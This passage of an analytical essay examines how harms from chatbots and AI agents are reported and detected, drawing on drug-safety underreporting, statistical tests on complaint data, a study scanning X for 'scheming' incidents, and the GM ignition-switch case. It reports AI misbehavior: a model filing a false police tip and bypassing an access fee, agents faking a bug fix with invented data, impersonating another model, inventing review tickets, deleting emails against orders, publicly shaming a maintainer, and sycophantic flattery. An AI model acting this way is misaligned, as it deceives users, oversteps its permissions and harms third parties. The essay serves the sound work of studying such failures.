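Still, seven complaints in two and a half years is very few compared with hundreds of thousands of people a week. If ChatGPT made things worse for only one in a thousand of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 560 people in one week, or 80 for each complaint. The true fraction could be much lower or higher, so nobody can calculate a reporting rate from the seven complaints.

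There is some reason to think that ChatGPT often responded badly. In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the previous version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 27 percent of them, and the updated version in 92 percent. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the earlier model's failure rate in ordinary use would have been much lower. But the company estimates that in real conversations of this kind, the update cut the rate of undesired responses by 65 percent. If that is right, users had been getting them nearly three times as often before. Hardly any of these responses show up in the FTC's records. OpenAI measured them by examining conversations instead of relying on complaints.

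### A benchmark from medicine

Researchers have measured reporting rates much more thoroughly for drugs than for chatbots. Most countries ask doctors and other health workers to report suspected side effects. To find out how many go unreported, researchers monitor a group of patients closely, count the reactions themselves, and check how many were reported.

In a 2006 review, Hazell and Shakir found 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates of the share of adverse drug reactions that went unreported. The median was 94 percent, as summarized in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent. Studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug had a lower median, 85 percent.

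That range makes it risky to estimate the total number of reactions by multiplying the number of reports. Ten reports would mean about 56 reactions if 82 percent go unreported, but 500 if 98 percent do, and a regulator who sees only the reports can't tell which is right.

Even the worst drug reactions often go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin come off. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its national monitoring program received reports of only 4 percent, or about 27, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review describes an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at a single center, where staff had reported 71.6 percent of cases. The Australian cases covered a wider range of reactions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the low Canadian rate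 was not inevitable.

Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a drug reaction. Drug makers have also misled regulators. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

Drug reactions are in some ways easier to report than harms from chatbots. The person reporting a drug reaction is often a trained professional who has examined the patient, and there is an official place to send the report. A chatbot user in distress has neither advantage. Typically, about 6 percent of drug reactions are reported, and the rate for chatbot harms is probably no higher, although nobody has measured it.

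### Estimating silence from duplicate reports

The medical studies needed someone to count the reactions. Without such a count, a low number of reports could mean either that little went wrong or that few people reported what did. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to distinguish the two using the reports alone, provided that several people can report the same problem.

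One study examined requests that residents make to their city, for instance about a dangerous tree. The city learns from the first report that the problem exists, but not how long it has existed. Later reports about the same tree show how readily people report it. If a second and a third person call within days, the first caller probably didn't take long either. If nobody else calls for months, the tree may have been dangerous for a long time before anyone reported it.

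In the simplest version of the model, residents report an open problem at random moments but at a constant average rate *λ*, so that the number of reports in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The average wait from the start of the problem to the first report is then 1/*λ*. To estimate *λ*, the researchers start a clock for each problem when the first report arrives. They stop it when the city inspects or works on the problem, or after a fixed maximum period such as 100 days. Then they divide the number of further reports by the total time on all the clocks:

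*λ* = (reports after the first, summed over all problems) ÷ (time observed after the first report, summed over all problems)

Suppose the city observes three trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after the first report and receives two, zero and one further reports. That makes three reports in 60 days, or 0.05 a day, so people took an average of 20 days to first report such a tree. The choice of when to stop observing matters, because if the researchers always stopped just before the second report, they would count no further reports and learn nothing about the reporting rate. They also built a more detailed version in which the rate depends on the type of problem and the neighborhood.

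Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York from June 2017 to June 2020, and to more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. New Yorkers reported hazards more than three times as fast as illegal damage to trees. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For root, sewer and sidewalk problems, which are often underground, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. People are slowest to report what they can't easily see, which is consistent with the economics of credence goods.

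Within New York, reports came faster from neighborhoods that were denser, richer and whiter and had more college graduates, and more slowly from those with older residents and more families. Downtown Manhattan reported problems at about three times the rate of Queens, even after the researchers accounted for the type of problem. The slower reporting came on top of slower inspections and repairs. In Manhattan, problems with the most dangerous trees were typically resolved within two days of arising, compared with 14 days in Queens.

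These differences are between neighborhoods, so they don't show which individuals stay silent or why. Density and the share of Black residents had the same relationship to reporting in Chicago as in New York, but some other characteristics did not. People probably report problems with chatbots unevenly too, though not necessarily among the same groups, and a vendor that fixes whatever people complain about most will serve its most vocal users best.

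An AI vendor might be able to use the method. Liu and colleagues suggest software bugs as one application, since many users can encounter the same bug and report it separately. A coding agent that deletes files under certain conditions would fit. The vendor would have to recognize that two reports concern the same fault, which is harder than matching two calls about a tree on the same corner. The reports also have to be independent, which they no longer are once a post goes viral and thousands of people check their own conversations for the same behavior, as probably happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

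The method doesn't work well for private events. Liu and colleagues give bed bugs in an apartment and food poisoning as examples, because the people who might report them are likely to talk to each other. A conversation that feeds one user's delusion is even more private, because there is usually no second witness. The method also can't work if nobody makes a first report. To find problems in places where people report little, Liu and colleagues propose that the city send inspectors without waiting for a call.

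### People with nothing to return

The mother in Utah was not an OpenAI customer, and the conversations were her son's. But she at least knew which chatbot was involved, which outsiders often don't.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, using a form on the department's website for unsolved cases. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, which doesn't indicate that an AI wrote it.

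*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists four categories of such actions, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. In one case, a model sent the police a false tip that no customer had asked for. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, which makes the event hard to classify. The model may have treated the form as another exercise, which would make the tip a mistake, or it may have recognized that it was giving the police false evidence and continued.

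The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, flagged as spam, and confirmed that no detective had received it. The flag prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also left nobody at the department with a reason to look at the message. Even a detective who read it would probably have taken it for a vague tip from a member of the public. If it had pointed toward a real person, that person would have had even less chance of tracing it to an AI company.

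Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. Two days later it published its report, which described the impact of the cases it had found as minimal. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

The usual forms of market feedback could not have shortened that delay, because the Philadelphia police didn't know they had anything to complain about. The same is probably true of other organizations in Anthropic's report, such as those whose data Claude reached by working around a fee or an access token. Unless they studied their server logs, they would have seen only another visitor to their website.

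## Turning scattered reports into evidence

A vendor or regulator that receives complaints still has to work out whether they point to a fault in the product. Counting them is a start, but the count depends on many things besides how the product behaves.

The number of complaints about a product depends most of all on how much people use it. If one chatbot draws 100 complaints from a million conversations and another draws 500 from ten million, the second has half as many complaints per conversation. Vendors know how many conversations people have with their products, but outsiders mostly have to guess. They therefore can't tell from the 200 ChatGPT complaints that WIRED obtained from the FTC whether the chatbot was getting better or worse as its audience grew.

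Publicity increases the number of complaints too. People who read about a fault look for it in their own conversations, recognize it in earlier responses that puzzled them, and learn where to complain. A vendor can have the same effect by making its "report a problem" button easier to find. These additional complaints may all be true, and they can lead the vendor to cases it had missed. But a vendor that compares monthly totals may wrongly conclude that the product has become worse.

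Some complaints aren't sincere. In review bombing, a crowd floods a product with bad ratings, sometimes for reasons unrelated to its quality. Organizers used to need either many volunteers or one text that everyone copied, and copies are easy to spot. Now a language model can write 500 complaints that differ in wording, tone and detail. But an AI-written complaint can still be true, since someone who really lost their files may ask a chatbot to describe the loss. A vendor can check a complaint against the user's account and the session record, if it kept one, which a regulator with only the text can't do.

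### Comparing shares instead of counts

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around part of the problem. Its method tests whether one group of users files a disproportionate share of the complaints, rather than whether a product has many complaints overall. The group might be an age bracket, the speakers of one language or the users of one version of a model. If a news story makes everyone twice as likely to complain, the number of complaints doubles but each group's share stays the same.

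The method tests whether a group's share of reports is more than *β* times its share of users, where *β* is a factor the analyst picks. If a group makes up 10 percent of users and *β* is 2, the method tests whether the group files more than 20 percent of the reports.

A group can file too many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. To separate the two, the researchers divide the number of people who report by the number who suffer the harm, once for the group and once for all users. The analyst then has to assume a limit, *b*, on how many times larger the group's ratio could be than the overall one. By simple algebra,

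share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × (group's reports per harm ÷ overall reports per harm)

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. The left side is at least *β* and the bracket is at most *b*, so

relative risk ≥ *β*/*b*

In the paper's example, a group files at least 1.75 times as many reports as expected from its share of users, and no group reports harm more than 1.25 times as readily as the average. The group therefore suffers the harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average user.

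The same calculation applies to a model version that accounts for 10 percent of a chatbot's use and 30 percent of its complaints. Here *β* is 3. If users of that version are at most 1.5 times as likely as the average user to report a given harm, the version causes harm at least twice as often as average. Because the average includes the version itself, a version at exactly twice the average would cause harm 2.25 times as often as the rest.

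The bound then depends on *b*, which the complaints don't reveal. If users of the new version report three times as readily as average, the bound falls to 1 and the complaints show nothing. That could easily happen, because the first people to try a new model are often looking for faults in it. A vendor could measure *b* by checking a random sample of conversations for harm and seeing which ones led to complaints, but this would measure the harm directly, so the vendor would hardly need the formula. For bugs that many users share, it might take less work to estimate *b* from the timing of repeat reports, as Liu and colleagues did for New York's trees.

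Dai and colleagues also give a formula for how common the harm is within the group. It requires assumptions about how readily harmed members report (*t*) and how readily unharmed members report anyway (*f*), both as multiples of the average reporting rate among all users. The share of the group that suffers the harm is then at least (*β* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). With *β* = 1.5, *t* = 2 and *f* = 1, that is at least half the group. The figure is so high because the example assumes that harmed people report only twice as readily as the average user. Most chatbot users have nothing to complain about, so for a chatbot *t* might be 1,000. With the same *β* and *f*, the minimum would then be only about one group member in 2,000.

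Neither formula helps when a product harms all groups equally. If a chatbot flatters everyone, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, no age group or nationality will stand out. To detect this, the vendor would have to compare two versions while both are in use, and users would have to complain about the flattery rather than enjoy it.

### Testing while the reports come in

A vendor wants to know about a fault as early as possible, so it will check the figures after every new report. With an ordinary statistical test, this leads to false alarms, because the group's share of reports varies by chance and an analyst who checks often enough will eventually see it when it is unusually high. A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one.

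Dai and colleagues describe two kinds of test. One counts the group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a margin that widens as reports accumulate. The other treats the problem as a series of bets and usually needs fewer reports for the same guarantee.

The method works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from the group. For a group with 10 percent of users and *β* = 2, the bookmaker sets odds that are fair if the group files 20 percent of the reports. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 if the report comes from the group and by 0.8 if it doesn't. At a share of 20 percent, the average result is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the share is higher, a gambler who sizes the bets well will tend to get richer. The method adjusts the bet size after every report.

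A gambler in a fair or unfavorable game has at most a one in 10 chance of multiplying their money by 10, however long they play. This theorem is called Ville's inequality. An analyst who accepts a 10 percent risk of a false alarm can therefore start the gambler with $1, check the gambler's money after each report, and raise the alarm when it reaches $10.

Testing many groups increases the chance of a false alarm. The researchers correct for this by dividing the accepted risk by the number of groups. With 29 groups and a total risk of 10 percent, each group's gambler must turn $1 into $290 to raise an alarm. This takes less time than it might seem, because winnings compound.

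For the model version with 30 percent of complaints, the vendor can't simply set *β* to 3, because the recorded share is partly luck. It can test a lower value, such as *β* = 2. If the version's long-run share is 30 percent, this test will eventually raise the alarm. With 29 groups to test, though, even a gambler who had picked the best fixed bet in advance would typically need about 200 complaints. If the alarm is raised and *b* = 1.5, the vendor can conclude that the version's risk is at least 1.33 times the average. It would need more evidence to establish that the risk is twice the average.

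The guarantee assumes that the reports arrive independently from a stable pool. According to the paper, analysts can loosen this assumption, but a coordinated campaign would still defeat the test. At the odds above, ten reports in a row from the group turn $1 into about $357, which is enough for an alarm. Ten friends could file those reports in an afternoon, and so could one person with a language model and ten accounts. The test can't distinguish false reports from real ones, so someone has to check the reports before counting them.

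### Sixty-one reports of myocarditis

Dai and colleagues tried their method on a harm doctors already knew about, the increased risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) among young men who received COVID-19 vaccines. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. The researchers took the COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis and replayed them in the order they arrived.

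The researchers sorted people into 29 groups by age and sex. Government figures gave the share of vaccinated people by age and by sex but not by both together, so they multiplied the two to estimate each group's share. They chose *β* = 2, assuming that no group would file mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate, so if a group's rate was higher than that, its reports had to include some real cases.

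At *β* = 2, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by March 23, 2021. The table shows how many reports each version of the test needed to flag them. The approximate version uses a lower threshold, but its guarantee strictly holds only when there are many reports.

| *β* | Counting test, approximate | Counting test, exact | Betting-style test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 (February 22) | 69 (March 28) | 61 (March 23) |
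| 2.5 | 49 (March 10) | 74 (March 31) | 69 (March 28) |
| 3.0 | 70 (March 30) | 111 (April 20) | 80 (April 5) |

These results depend partly on the order of the reports. The researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, and in about 80 of the shuffles the betting-style test raised an alarm for at least one group within the first 100 reports. Correcting for the number of groups made only a small difference.

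Sixty-one is an encouragingly small number, given that the health authorities had no count of the unreported cases. But someone first had to choose to look for myocarditis, and the researchers chose it in hindsight. They suggest that a real administrator could have got the idea from case studies that doctors published in early 2021. That is plausible, but then the doctors would have discovered the problem, and the test would have identified whom it affected.

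An AI vendor would need the same kind of hint. If its complaint form has categories for rude answers and wrong answers but none for excessive agreement, testing each category will miss sycophancy. The main obstacle is thinking of the right harm, or finding it in thousands of complaints that describe it in different words. The statistics are easier. If the vendor tested 1,000 kinds of harm for each of the 29 groups, each gambler would have to reach $290,000 instead of $290, which takes only a little over twice as many reports about that harm.

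The vaccine data also had advantages that chatbot complaints lack. Doctors can diagnose myocarditis, professionals had a duty to report it, and the government knew roughly how many people of each age had received a dose.

### Aggregated individual reporting

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, first circulated in June 2025, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe the kind of institution that could run such tests on AI products. They define aggregated individual reporting as a process in which people affected by one AI system report their experiences, an administrator analyzes the reports together as they accumulate, and certain patterns lead to action. The reports must all concern the same system so that the patterns identify problems someone can fix.

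The vendor, a client or an outsider might run the reporting system. A vendor can match complaints to software updates and change the product, but it can also ignore what it finds. An outsider, such as a charity, can publish embarrassing results, but it sees only what people send it. A client, such as a hospital that uses an AI system to write up doctors' appointments, is in between. If its clinicians keep correcting the same error, say with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and press the vendor to fix it.

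The paper contrasts two American systems that collect reports from the public. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to answer the customer. As far as Dai and colleagues know, patterns in the complaints have not led to further enforcement or new laws, although academics who analyzed the same complaints together found worrying trends. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, because they can conclude little from one patient's chest pain.

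Most vendors' support desks probably resemble the CFPB more than VAERS. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy and 400 customers complain, the support staff may satisfy each customer with a refund and mark all 400 cases as resolved, while the chatbot keeps inventing the policy.

Social media sometimes aggregates complaints instead. Dai and colleagues suspect that OpenAI could see from likes and reposts that many people had the same complaint about the GPT-4o update. They consider this lucky, because the flattery affected almost everyone and was easy to capture in a funny screenshot. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while talking to ChatGPT. Those were long, separate stories about private lives, and although magazines covered them, they did not lead to a comparable public reversal. The researchers acknowledge that the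 delusions were also a harder problem, which restoring an older version would not have solved.

No mainstream AI product appears to have a full system for aggregating individual reports. Existing incident databases serve a different purpose. The AI Incident Database, for example, mostly collects news stories about all kinds of AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries from May to July 2026. Those entries cover AI products worldwide, so there are far too few to compare two versions of one chatbot.

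FairFare, a crowdsourcing tool that collects ride-hailing drivers' pay records, turned their suspicions about underpayment into statistics that drivers used to organize and that influenced legislation. The paper also acknowledges how such projects can fail. Too few people may report, and some will try to manipulate the system. Projects run by outsiders often depend on grants and end when the funding runs out. The researchers regard these as problems to solve by building such systems and watching how people use them. That is reasonable, but it means the case for aggregated reporting about AI still rests mostly on evidence from other industries.

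### Searching X for scheming

The closest thing to a running system is a project that collects complaints without asking anyone to file them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts in which people shared evidence of AI systems acting covertly or against instructions. The search covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project.

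The researchers looked for posts that mentioned AI together with a term for scheming or a reaction such as shock or fear. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded plainly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. The researchers counted posts that scored at least 5 as credible and merged those that described the same event.

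| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| After the first screening | 183,420 |
| After scoring (5 or more out of 9) | 895 |
| After merging duplicates | 698 |

The 698 are "scheming-related incidents", a broader category than scheming. An agent can qualify by openly disobeying its user, or by hiding something without pursuing a goal of its own. About three quarters of the incidents (516) received the lowest passing score, which the researchers defined as clear evidence that was partial, involved minor behavior, or raised doubts about credibility. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8, and none scored 9.

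That one concerned matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. After its proposed change to the code was rejected, an AI agent published a blog post that shamed the volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

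Shambaugh was not the agent's customer, but he could complain because the agent had attacked him publicly and by name. The public attack and his own written account make this incident much easier to check than most. Because the attack was public, it is hard to call the behavior covert. The incident scored highest in a paper about scheming, and it is a striking case of misaligned behavior, but it is probably not scheming in the strict sense.

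Others fit the word better. A coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug and invented data to make the fix look real, "so you'd stop being angry". An agent built on the Chinese model Kimi failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. For months, xAI's Grok falsely told a user that human teams were reviewing their suggested edits to Grokipedia, the company's encyclopedia, and supplied ticket numbers and deadlines. ChatGPT misled the user in Pennsylvania in much the same way.

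To check the scoring, the researchers had two human experts each score the same 52 posts. The experts' agreement was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77, so the researchers used it to score the rest.

This shows that the model can apply the rubric about as well as a person can, but not how many of the 698 incidents are genuine. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behavior, whereas only about one in 200 of the posts that reached the scoring stage passed it. If the model wrongly passed just one post in 400, about 460 of the 895 credible reports would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts is too small to rule that out. The researchers also used the same posts to pick the best of nine models and to measure its performance,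 which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

A paper from the UK AI Security Institute, described in the Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15*, faulted some studies of scheming for basing their claims on anecdotes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly answer that criticism, because their 698 cases come from ordinary use rather than from experiments designed to provoke bad behavior. But the cases are still anecdotes, and each depends on what one user chose to show. The columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi goes further and argues that the report relies on its language where it should rely on data. His criticism is fair when applied to the word "scheming", which covers a lot of plain disobedience in the report. It is less fair to the researchers, who say themselves that they can rarely establish scheming in any single case.

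### Did misbehavior really increase?

The project's best-known finding is a trend. The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The difference is far too large to be chance variation from day to day, but that leaves several explanations, because the number of incidents is a product of three things:

incidents = uses of AI × misbehavior per use × share of misbehavior that someone posts with convincing evidence

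If people used AI agents three times as much in the last month as in the first, and were 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence when something went wrong, the number of such posts would rise 4.8-fold even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to rule out a general increase in complaining. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction 1.3-fold. Both grew much more slowly than the incidents, so people weren't simply complaining more about AI.

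Growth in the use of agents is harder to rule out as a cause of the rise. Unlike a chatbot that only talks, an agent can delete files or send emails, so a shift from chatbots to agents would produce more incidents even if total AI use and discussion hardly changed. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents, came out in November 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released models better suited to agents before the search ended. OpenClaw agents appear in several incidents, including one in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. The researchers list wider adoption as one possible cause but give no figures for agent use.

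Posts on X are an unrepresentative sample. The site's users include many software developers and AI enthusiasts, who notice odd behavior, know how to document it and enjoy discussing it. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), software developers posted most of the incidents that the project recorded in 2026. Their *b* in the relative risk formula is probably high, and nobody outside the companies knows their share of users, so the figures can't show whether coding agents misbehave more than other products or which vendor's model is worst. A constant bias toward developers wouldn't by itself produce a rising trend, but it would if developers also took up agents fastest, which seems likely.

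Screenshots are another weakness, because anyone can edit an image or crop out the instruction that provoked the behavior. Shared conversation links are more reliable, but they mostly cover chatbots, and many of the most interesting cases involve agents that work in other software. The scoring model had instructions to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible claims, which should remove clumsy fakes, but a careful forger who knows what impresses safety researchers would probably get through.

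Even a genuine screenshot may mislead when part of the evidence is the AI system's own confession. One agent recommended a design that kept it in charge and, when the user confronted it, admitted to a "control bias". A sycophantic model will readily agree with an accusation, so such a confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The researchers also warn that the reasoning a model writes out before answering doesn't always reflect what led to the answer. Incidents in which files disappeared or an email went out are more convincing than those in which a model described its motives.

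The project has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory. In August 2026, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Observatory's count had almost doubled in a month. A Chinese news report, Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the figures as 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, with a total of 1,664 for the year so far.

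Those numbers look less dramatic next to the original study. The study's last "month", which was 32 days long, averaged 10 incidents a day, and July averaged 9.9. If the observatory kept the same method, July's rate was back to the level of February and March after a much quieter June. If people used agents more in July than in the winter, then either the agents misbehaved less often per use or users had grown tired of posting about it. The vendors could narrow this down by publishing how many agent sessions they run each month.

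## How long the signal takes

Dai and colleagues' test needed 61 reports to single out young men in the vaccine data. The time an AI vendor would take to collect that many depends on how many people use the product, how often it fails, and how many users complain when it does.

### Five parts of the delay

Suppose a home robot very occasionally throws away its owner's medicine while tidying up. Before the company can detect the fault, it usually has to happen more than once. An owner has to notice that the pills are gone, suspect the robot rather than a visitor, and report the problem. Someone at the company then has to recognize that several reports describe the same fault. The signal delay ends there, but robots may keep throwing away medicine until engineers find the cause, test a fix and send it to every robot.

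OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o, received complaints about it and withdrew it within about four days, whereas NHTSA spent four years investigating cars that braked for no apparent reason.

The time spent waiting for failures and reports can be estimated. Let *p* be the probability that the product fails in a single use, *r* the reporting rate, and *k* the number of reports the vendor needs before it recognizes a pattern. Each use then leads to a report with probability *p* × *r*, so one report takes 1/(*p*·*r*) uses on average, and *k* reports take *k* times as many:

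expected uses before the alarm = *k*/(*p*·*r*)

With *k* = 50, a failure in one use per million and a reporting rate of 5 percent, the alarm takes 50 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.05), or one billion, uses. A chatbot that answers a billion messages a day gets there in one day. A fleet of 10,000 home robots that each do 20 tasks a day needs 5,000 days, or about 13.7 years. Chance changes this only modestly, and in about two thirds of cases the robots' alarm would come after 12 to 16 years. Their first failure would typically happen within a week or so.

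Both products fail about 1,000 times before the alarm, though the chatbot's users experience all of those failures in a day. The number of failures is *k*/*r*, which doesn't depend on how many people use the product.

The formula assumes that *p* and *r* stay constant, that failures are independent of each other, that every report is true, and that someone counts all the reports about the same fault together. It also leaves out the time people take to notice and report a failure. That time hardly matters for the robots, but it could easily be the longest part of the delay for the chatbot. If users take a month to find out that some advice was wrong, the alarm comes after a month, however many messages the chatbot answers.

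The number *k* is the hardest of the three to choose. Suppose a vendor gets 10,000 complaints a week about poor answers, for many different reasons. Even if the product doesn't change, chance will typically move that number up or down by about 100, the square root of 10,000. The vendor couldn't distinguish 50 extra complaints from chance, and might need 300 extra in one week to be confident that something had happened. The robot maker, by contrast, gets only one report every 100 days, so by the time the second arrives, the person who read the first may have forgotten it or left.

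Frequent software updates make this worse. If the robot maker releases a new version every three months, each version does about 18 million tasks and produces, on average, 0.9 reports of the fault. If the maker counts complaints separately for each version, it will practically never reach 50. Restarting the count is reasonable in principle, since an update may have removed the fault, in which case old complaints are no evidence against the current product. But if the fault remains, each restart discards evidence that still applies. The maker can combine the counts only if it knows that complaints about different versions concern the same fault, for instance because its engineers can reproduce it in each one.

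Chatbots can have the same problem when failures are rarer. At one failure per billion messages, the chatbot in the example would need about 2.7 years to produce 50 reports, and its vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

### The GM ignition switch

General Motors (GM) sold several small cars whose ignition switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" when the driver's knee bumped the keys. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and its US recalls over the switch eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

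The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015) examined what NHTSA knew before the recall. The earliest complaint in its timeline dates from May 2003, almost 11 years earlier. That September, a Saturn Ion driver reported that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed this complaint under headlight switches, among other things.

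In June 2005, the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM. Her dealer's service manager had turned the ignition switch by hitting her keychain with his knee. "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," she wrote. Customers had noticed and reported the fault, and she had correctly identified its cause, which most chatbot users could not do.

NHTSA then failed to recognize the pattern, partly because the switch caused two different symptoms. Some owners complained that the engine stalled and others that the air bags had not inflated in a crash, and only someone who knew that the switch controlled both would connect the complaints. GM's reports to NHTSA made this harder, because GM filed one employee's account of the problem under engine cooling, another's under electrical faults, and a bulletin to dealers under steering.

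In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash concluded that the key had probably turned to "accessory" and prevented the air bags from inflating. The trooper's report cited five complaints from NHTSA's public website about Cobalts switching off on the road, three of which mentioned a knee or leg. Two employees of NHTSA's defects office reviewed the report later that year, but neither recorded its finding. NHTSA collected thousands of complaints but did not find the explanation that the trooper reached with five complaints and a wrecked car.

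In September 2007, an NHTSA screener proposed investigating the air bags in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel declined in November without documenting why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had believed the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An investigator had also found that the two models drew air bag complaints at about the same rate as similar cars. The panel asked for someone to monitor the problem, but the screener assigned to do so left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010, another screener reconsidered the proposal after new complaints but dropped it because the complaint rate was falling.

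Between January 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected models. Many of them must have concerned other faults, but the total gives an idea of how much the staff had to search. In 2014, a single employee did the first screening of all complaints about all vehicles, roughly 330 a day, and worked on other tasks for about half of each day. Assuming an eight-hour day, he had about 45 seconds per complaint. He passed on about 10 percent to eight screeners who were more specialized. He estimated that 50 to 75 percent of complaints named the wrong part and that about a quarter lacked the detail needed to judge them.

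NHTSA introduced this two-stage screening only in 2010, so it can't explain the earlier failures, but it didn't help with GM's cars. NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected models between 2013, when specialized screeners had to start recording their reasons, and the recall. The first screener forwarded 27, or 3 percent. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front air bags had failed to inflate, and the specialists set those 11 aside because they saw either no trend worth acting on or little hazard.

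The audit also shows that *k* isn't fixed. Screeners said that once the agency had rejected a proposal, they needed ever more incidents to reopen it. In 2014, the head of the defects office turned down an investigation of cars that suddenly lost their power steering, because he considered the hazard minimal. The problem had drawn over 1,000 complaints by that November. Legal reporting deadlines would not have helped much in the GM case, because NHTSA already had the reports.

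### Three faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, Anthropic took about a month to start fixing faults that its users were complaining about, even though an AI vendor can look up its own records and change its software within hours. That ability should make a vendor much faster than a car regulator.

According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first fault appeared on August 5, when a routing error sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a longer context window. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, in the software that translates the model's code for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's choices.

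On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Users started reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these reports from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The first fixes came between September 2 and 4, and the last finished rolling out on September 18, more than six weeks after the first fault.

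These faults were malfunctions rather than misaligned behavior. Anthropic attributed them to "infrastructure bugs alone". They are still useful for measuring delay because the company published exact dates.

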